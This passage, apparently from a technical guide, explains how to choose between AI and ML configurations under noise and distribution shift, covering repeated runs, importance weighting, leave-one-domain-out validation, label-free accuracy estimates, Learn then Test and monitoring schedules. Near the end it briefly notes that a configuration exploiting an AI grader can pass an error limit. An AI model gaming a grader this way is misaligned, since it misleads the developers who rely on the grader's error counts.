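Repeated runs hardly help when the configurations are tested on different tasks, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks each one happened to get. When they are tested on the same tasks, repetition removes most of the remaining noise. A developer comparing two search methods, rather than two finished configurations, has to repeat the whole search, as Hu and Tang did with their eight runs.

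How to combine repeated runs depends on how people will use the system. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models three times each on 36 long research and engineering tasks. The gap between the strongest and weakest model was 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they averaged the three runs, but 0.122 when they took the best run on each task. The weaker models could often reach a good solution, but less reliably. The harness can also affect reliability. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code were more consistent in their makers' own harnesses than in a shared one, while their best runs were about as good in either.

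The average score is the right measure for a user who will run the agent once. The best score of three runs matters only if the user can afford three runs and has a trustworthy way to tell which result is best, but it can then change the choice. Li and colleagues estimate that a run cost $89.9 on average with Claude Opus 4.7 and $16.5 with GPT-5.5. One run of Opus 4.7 scored 0.739 on average, while the best of three runs of GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for about $50.

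Once the choice is final, the developer should run the winning configuration and the current one on a held-out set. If the two disagree on about 10% of items, measuring the difference to within 5 points takes about 150 items, within 3 points about 430, and within 2 points about 960. If the developer then picks another configuration and tests it on the same items, those items become a second selection set. If the difference is smaller than its margin of error, the test hasn't shown that the new configuration is better, and the developer can reasonably choose based on cost or simplicity.

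## How should one choose when the inputs in use will differ?

A held-out set shows which configuration is better on inputs like its own. If the inputs in use come in a different mix, the other configuration may be the better choice. Suppose a company's test contains 80% short requests (type A) and 20% long ones (type B), but its customers send 30% short and 70% long:

| | Type A | Type B | Score on the test | Score in use |
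|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | 90% | 50% | 82.0% | 62.0% |
| Configuration 2 | 82% | 74% | 80.4% | 76.4% |

Configuration 1 does better by 1.6 points on the test but worse by 14.4 points in use. A larger test with the same mix of inputs would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

### Reweighting the test

If the company knows the mix in use, it can correct the score without new labels. Let p(x) be the share of type x in the test and q(x) its share in use. Then

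score in use = Σ q(x) × accuracy(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × accuracy(x).

Each test item therefore counts q(x)/p(x) times. The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for short requests (type A) and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for long ones (type B). In a test of 1,000 items, configuration 1 gets 720 of the 800 short requests right and 100 of the 200 long ones, and (0.375 × 720 + 3.5 × 100)/1,000 gives the correct 62.0%. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Sugiyama and colleagues applied it to cross-validation in 2007 to choose between models.

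The correction costs precision, because the result now depends mostly on 200 items. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390.

The 1,000 items are worth about 390 drawn from real use. More short requests would hardly help, so the company should add long ones.

Real inputs seldom fall into just two types. Developers can instead train a classifier to tell test inputs from unlabelled inputs in use, with equal numbers of each. If it gives an input an 80% chance of coming from use, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This approach suits engineering design, because designers know a new part's dimensions long before they have the resources to simulate it. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) uses importance weighting to choose between models that predict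 the results of such simulations. It cites several studies in which the choice of settings often mattered more than the method for adapting a model to new inputs.

Importance weighting fails if the same input calls for a different answer in use than in the test. If customers expect another style of reply to long requests, configuration 2's 74% no longer applies, but the weighted score still uses it. Weighting also fails if some inputs in use never appear in the test, since no weight can make up for missing items. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, note that an evaluator without labels from use can't directly test whether the correct answers have stayed the same.

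Inputs that are merely rare in the test are also a problem, because a few items get very large weights. Lawal and colleagues included a weighted method that can return no margin of error when it has too little relevant data. Under severe changes it returned none for 85% of points on average, and just as often when they supplied the exact weights. Withholding a margin was sensible, because for the few old concrete samples that did get one, the margin contained the true strength only 67% of the time, against a target of 95%.

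Test data may lack labels for some cases, and not at random. For example, a hospital may know the diagnosis only for patients whom a doctor sent for a scan. Ulichney and Coston correct for this with an additional weight. If doctors scanned half of the patients of a certain kind, each scanned patient gets a weight of 2. If that kind is also 3.5 times as common at the new hospital, the weight becomes 7. The researchers combine this weighting with a model that predicts the size of the error for each new patient. In experiments that included intensive-care records, the combined estimate tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected only for the missing labels or only for the shift in inputs. But it assumes that doctors' decisions to scan depended only on recorded information, which would be false if they scanned patients who looked unwell without recording how they looked.

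### Withholding whole domains

Often a developer has no inputs from the place of use at all, but does have data from several other places, such as four hospitals. Researchers call each source a domain, and call the task of building a model for an unseen one domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compare three ways to choose a model's settings for it:

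- **Pooled validation** holds out some items from every domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains without one domain, tests on it, and repeats this for each domain. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on everything. It assumes that the new domain differs from the old ones roughly as they differ from each other.
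- **Oracle selection** uses labelled items from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed it only 20 looks per algorithm and don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for selecting a model, since any such rule relies on an assumption about the new domain. If two research groups tune their models differently, readers may credit an algorithm with a gain that came from the tuning.

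Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks under common conditions. Plain training, which just minimises the average error over all the domains, did better on average than the best published methods on four image datasets. On PACS, a set of pictures in four artistic styles, it reached 85.7% against 84.5%, though part of that gain may come from using a larger network than most earlier work on PACS did. Comparing algorithms under equal conditions is fairer, and in the published version none of the fourteen tested beat plain training by more than one point. When algorithms differ so little, the way of choosing settings can easily matter more. *Finding Lost Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that these algorithms work mainly by making models simpler or more complex, so the selection rule matters at least as much as the mechanism.

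In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026), the first leave-one-domain-out rule tested did not improve accuracy on the new domain, although this kind of validation seems the natural choice because it simulates facing an unfamiliar domain. The rule averaged a configuration's mean score on the withheld domains with its worst one. Compared with pooled validation under the same search method, it lowered accuracy on the new domain by 0.121 points on PACS, where the interval included zero, and by 0.344 points on product reviews, where it did not.

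Zaveri then designed a gentler rule using two other datasets. It keeps the 16 configurations out of 64 that do best in pooled validation, then picks the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation across withheld domains. Scores of 90, 80 and 70 give 80 − 8.2 = 71.8, while scores of 78, 77 and 76 give 77 − 0.8 = 76.2, so the rule picks the steadier configuration. Zaveri fixed the rule before trying it on two new datasets with 14 target domains in total. The rule beat pooled validation by 0.097 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five domains and worse on nine, with individual results ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3.

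The extra training had no demonstrable benefit, though the two rules may not be equally good, since the interval allows for a gain or a loss of more than half a point. All 14 configurations that the new rule chose had a better robustness score on the old domains than the pooled choice, but only five did better on the new domain.

Zaveri offers several possible explanations but doesn't claim to have established any. The differences between the old domains may be unlike the difference that matters next. For example, one can learn little from four hospitals with different scanners about a fifth with different patients. Leave-one-domain-out validation also trains each trial model on fewer domains than the final one, such as two instead of three. The best settings for the smaller training set may not suit the larger one. The standard deviation or minimum of three noisy scores is noisier still,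 which makes the winner's curse worse. A score can also separate good configurations from bad ones but misrank the best few. On the development datasets, where Zaveri measured all 64 configurations on each new domain, pooled validation's choice was on average only 0.9 points below the best available, so a cleverer rule could have improved on it only slightly.

### When the test labels have shifted

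Developers sometimes choose a checkpoint using the same test items used to compute the published score. How much this inflates the score can depend on whether the test's labels match those in the training data. *What Does LOL Measure?* (Srinivasan, 2026) studied programs that brighten dark photographs. Each item pairs a dark photograph with a well-lit one of the same scene, which serves as the label. The score, in decibels (dB), rises as the program's output gets closer to the label, and a 2 dB increase corresponds to about 37% less squared error.

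Srinivasan trained a small network and saved it every 1,000 steps, then compared the checkpoint with the best test score to the one that did best on 50 pairs held out from the training data:

| Benchmark | Test images | How the test labels differ from the training labels | Runs | Gain in test score from choosing on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOL-v1 | 15 | stronger colours, similar brightness | 3 | 0.08 to 0.16 dB |
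| LOLv2-Real | 100 | 14% darker | 2 | 0.92 and 2.03 dB |

In both runs on LOLv2-Real, the selected checkpoint came from step 2,000 of 20,000. It was undertrained and still left photographs too dark, which brought its output closer to the darker test labels. On the held-out training pairs, it scored about 3 dB below the best checkpoint. Luck alone should have inflated the score more on LOL-v1's 15 test images than on LOLv2-Real's 100, so the shift is the likelier cause. LOL-v1's labels had also shifted, but presumably no checkpoint happened to produce their stronger colours. The experiment shows that this can happen, but one network design and five runs are too few to establish how often.

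The early checkpoint would have been the right choice if users had wanted darker pictures. But the test labels were darker only because the benchmark's makers used the last 100 images in the collection instead of a random sample. Choosing on target data therefore makes sense only when the target reflects what people want.

Srinivasan also describes an easy way to detect such a shift by comparing how programs that never learned from the benchmark's labels score on its training and test images. On LOLv2-Real, seven such programs scored 2.4 to 5.5 dB higher on the test images than on the training images. On a synthetic benchmark with no shift, their scores on the two sets differed by at most 0.4 dB.

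### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled inputs from use are usually plentiful, and several methods try to estimate accuracy from them alone. Garg and colleagues published one in 2022 that uses the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the labelled test items. The evaluator finds the confidence level that 80% of the model's test answers exceed, say 0.7, and then finds the percentage of its answers in use that exceed 0.7. If 65% do, the estimated accuracy is 65%. This assumes that the relationship between confidence and correctness stays the same when the inputs change.

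Another method compares two models' answers. When they give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of inputs, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85%. This limit requires no assumption about the inputs, but estimating accuracy from agreement does, because two models that make the same mistake also agree. Baek and colleagues reported in 2022 that when models' accuracies on old and new data fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree often fall on nearly the same line. An evaluator can then find the line without labels for the inputs in use, but needs those labels to check that the accuracies follow it.

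Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *Transductive Model Selection Under Prior Probability Shift*, choose a classifier separately for each batch of unlabelled inputs. Their motivating case is an epidemic, in which more people are ill but the illness looks the same. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

| | Ill people it flags | Healthy people it clears | Accuracy if 10% are ill | Accuracy if 60% are ill |
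|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 70% | 95% | 92.5% | 80% |
| Classifier 2 | 90% | 85% | 85.5% | 88% |

Classifier 1 is better in normal times and classifier 2 in the epidemic. The clinic can use the batch to tell which situation applies. If classifier 1 flags 44% of the people in the batch and a share q are ill, then 0.70q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.44, which gives q = 60%, so the clinic should switch to classifier 2.

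Volpi and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate of this kind. Across several public datasets, the classifiers they chose for each batch averaged 77.1% accuracy, against 74.5% for ordinary validation. Most of the benefit came when the mix had changed a great deal. They created the batches by changing only the mix of right answers, so the method's central assumption held by design. Even then, the method sometimes did worse than ordinary validation, scoring 34.9% against 42.3% on a wine-quality dataset. If the illness also began to produce different symptoms, the 70%, the 95% and q would all be wrong.

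Optimisation can make such estimates wrong, because confidence and agreement are only proxies for accuracy. A common way to adapt a model to new inputs is to train it to answer them more confidently. Suppose a model answers 60% of the new inputs correctly, and its confidence exceeds the threshold on 62% of them. After such training, its confidence might exceed the threshold on 95% while it still answers 60% correctly, and the accuracy estimate would rise from 62% to 95%. Resetting the threshold on the labelled test wouldn't help if the model had become more confident only on the new inputs.

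Two models trained to copy each other's answers will agree almost everywhere, whether or not the answers are correct, and two classifiers that call every patient healthy agree perfectly. Choosing the configuration with the highest estimated accuracy has a milder form of the same problem, since it favours whichever is most overconfident on the new inputs. These estimates are safer when used as warnings about a model that nobody has tuned to raise them.

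### A small labelled sample

A few labels from real use avoid most of these assumptions. Suppose that on 30% of customers' requests, exactly one of the two configurations from the start is right. Configuration 2 would then score higher about 97% of the time with 50 randomly chosen, labelled requests, and more than 99% of the time with 100. The original test could still favour configuration 1 even with 1,000 items. Labels from use also reveal changes in the right answer, which importance weighting can't detect. If labels are expensive, an AI grader can score many more requests, with the human labels used to correct its average score, as in prediction-powered inference.

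A small sample can't show which configuration is better when they are only a point or two apart, and it describes only the period it came from. If the mix of requests is likely to keep changing, the company can instead compare each configuration's score on its worst group, which is 50% for configuration 1 and 74% for configuration 2. With two request types, accuracy under any mix lies between the two group scores, so configuration 2 never falls below 74%. The configurations have equal average accuracy when 75% of requests are short, and configuration 1 is better only above that share. A company that is sure of staying above 75% should still prefer configuration 1.

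The guarantee covers only changes in the mix of the chosen groups, and someone has to choose those groups. Small groups can also make the lowest score misleadingly low. If a configuration is right 80% of the time in each of ten groups, and the test has 50 items per group, its lowest measured score will average about 71% by chance alone. Group scores can still reveal failures that an average hides. Under the mild changes that Lawal and colleagues tested, the true value fell within the margin of error 5 to 10 percentage points less often in the worst group than on average.

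### Accepting only what passes

Sometimes the question is whether any configuration is safe enough to use. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as a set of hypothesis tests. The developer decides in advance on the highest acceptable error rate, α, and on an acceptable chance of approving anything worse, δ. For N configurations, the simplest version then works as follows:

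1. Assume that each configuration's true error rate is above α.
2. Calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were α.
3. Approve the configuration only if its p-value is at most δ/N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every approved configuration has a true error rate of α or less. The developer can pick any of them, even the one with the best score on the same items, without losing the guarantee. If no configuration passes, the method approves none.

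For example, with 20 configurations, 500 labelled items, α = 10% and δ = 5%, each p-value must be at most 0.25%, which allows no more than 31 errors, or 6.2%. A configuration with a true error rate of 5% would pass about nine times in ten. One with a true rate of 8% is also acceptable but would pass less than one time in ten.

A developer can loosen this requirement by ranking the configurations beforehand, using other data. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is valid to test them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. Each configuration then passes if it makes at most 38 errors, but once one fails, none of the later ones can be chosen.

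The guarantee holds only if the labelled items come from the same source as the inputs in use. Suppose the company ran the procedure on 2,000 items with its original mix of 80% short requests, and set α at 20%. With typical results, configuration 1 would make 360 errors and pass, while configuration 2 would make 392 and fail. The company would then approve only configuration 1, which gets 38% of its customers' requests wrong.

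The guarantee also applies only to an average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the expected loss on a new input, so risk can be low even when the system does badly on one group. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several limits at once, and a developer could set one for each group if each has enough labelled items. If an AI grader counts the errors, the limit applies only to the errors it detects, so a configuration that exploits the grader can pass.

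### When to check again

A choice that was right at launch can become wrong even if the system doesn't change. The company can track the share of short requests every day with almost no effort, and it already knows that configuration 1 becomes the better choice above 75%. Volpi and colleagues suggest keeping all the trained classifiers and choosing again whenever a new batch arrives. That makes switching quick, but their method would not detect a change in what the answers mean.

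Labelled checks therefore need their own schedule, with an extra check after any change to the model, prompt, harness or users. The number of requests labelled determines how small a rise in errors a check can reliably detect. Suppose a system normally gets 10% of requests wrong and the company labels 200 random requests each month. If it raised an alarm whenever a month's result was significantly worse at the usual 5% level, it would have up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising an alarm only at 33 errors or more keeps that chance below 5%. Each monthly check would then have about a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. The company could look for smaller rises by also adding up the errors over several months.

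The system's own decisions can distort these checks. If a hospital scans only the patients its classifier flags, it will never learn about the ill patients the classifier cleared. It would also have to scan a small random sample of the cleared patients.
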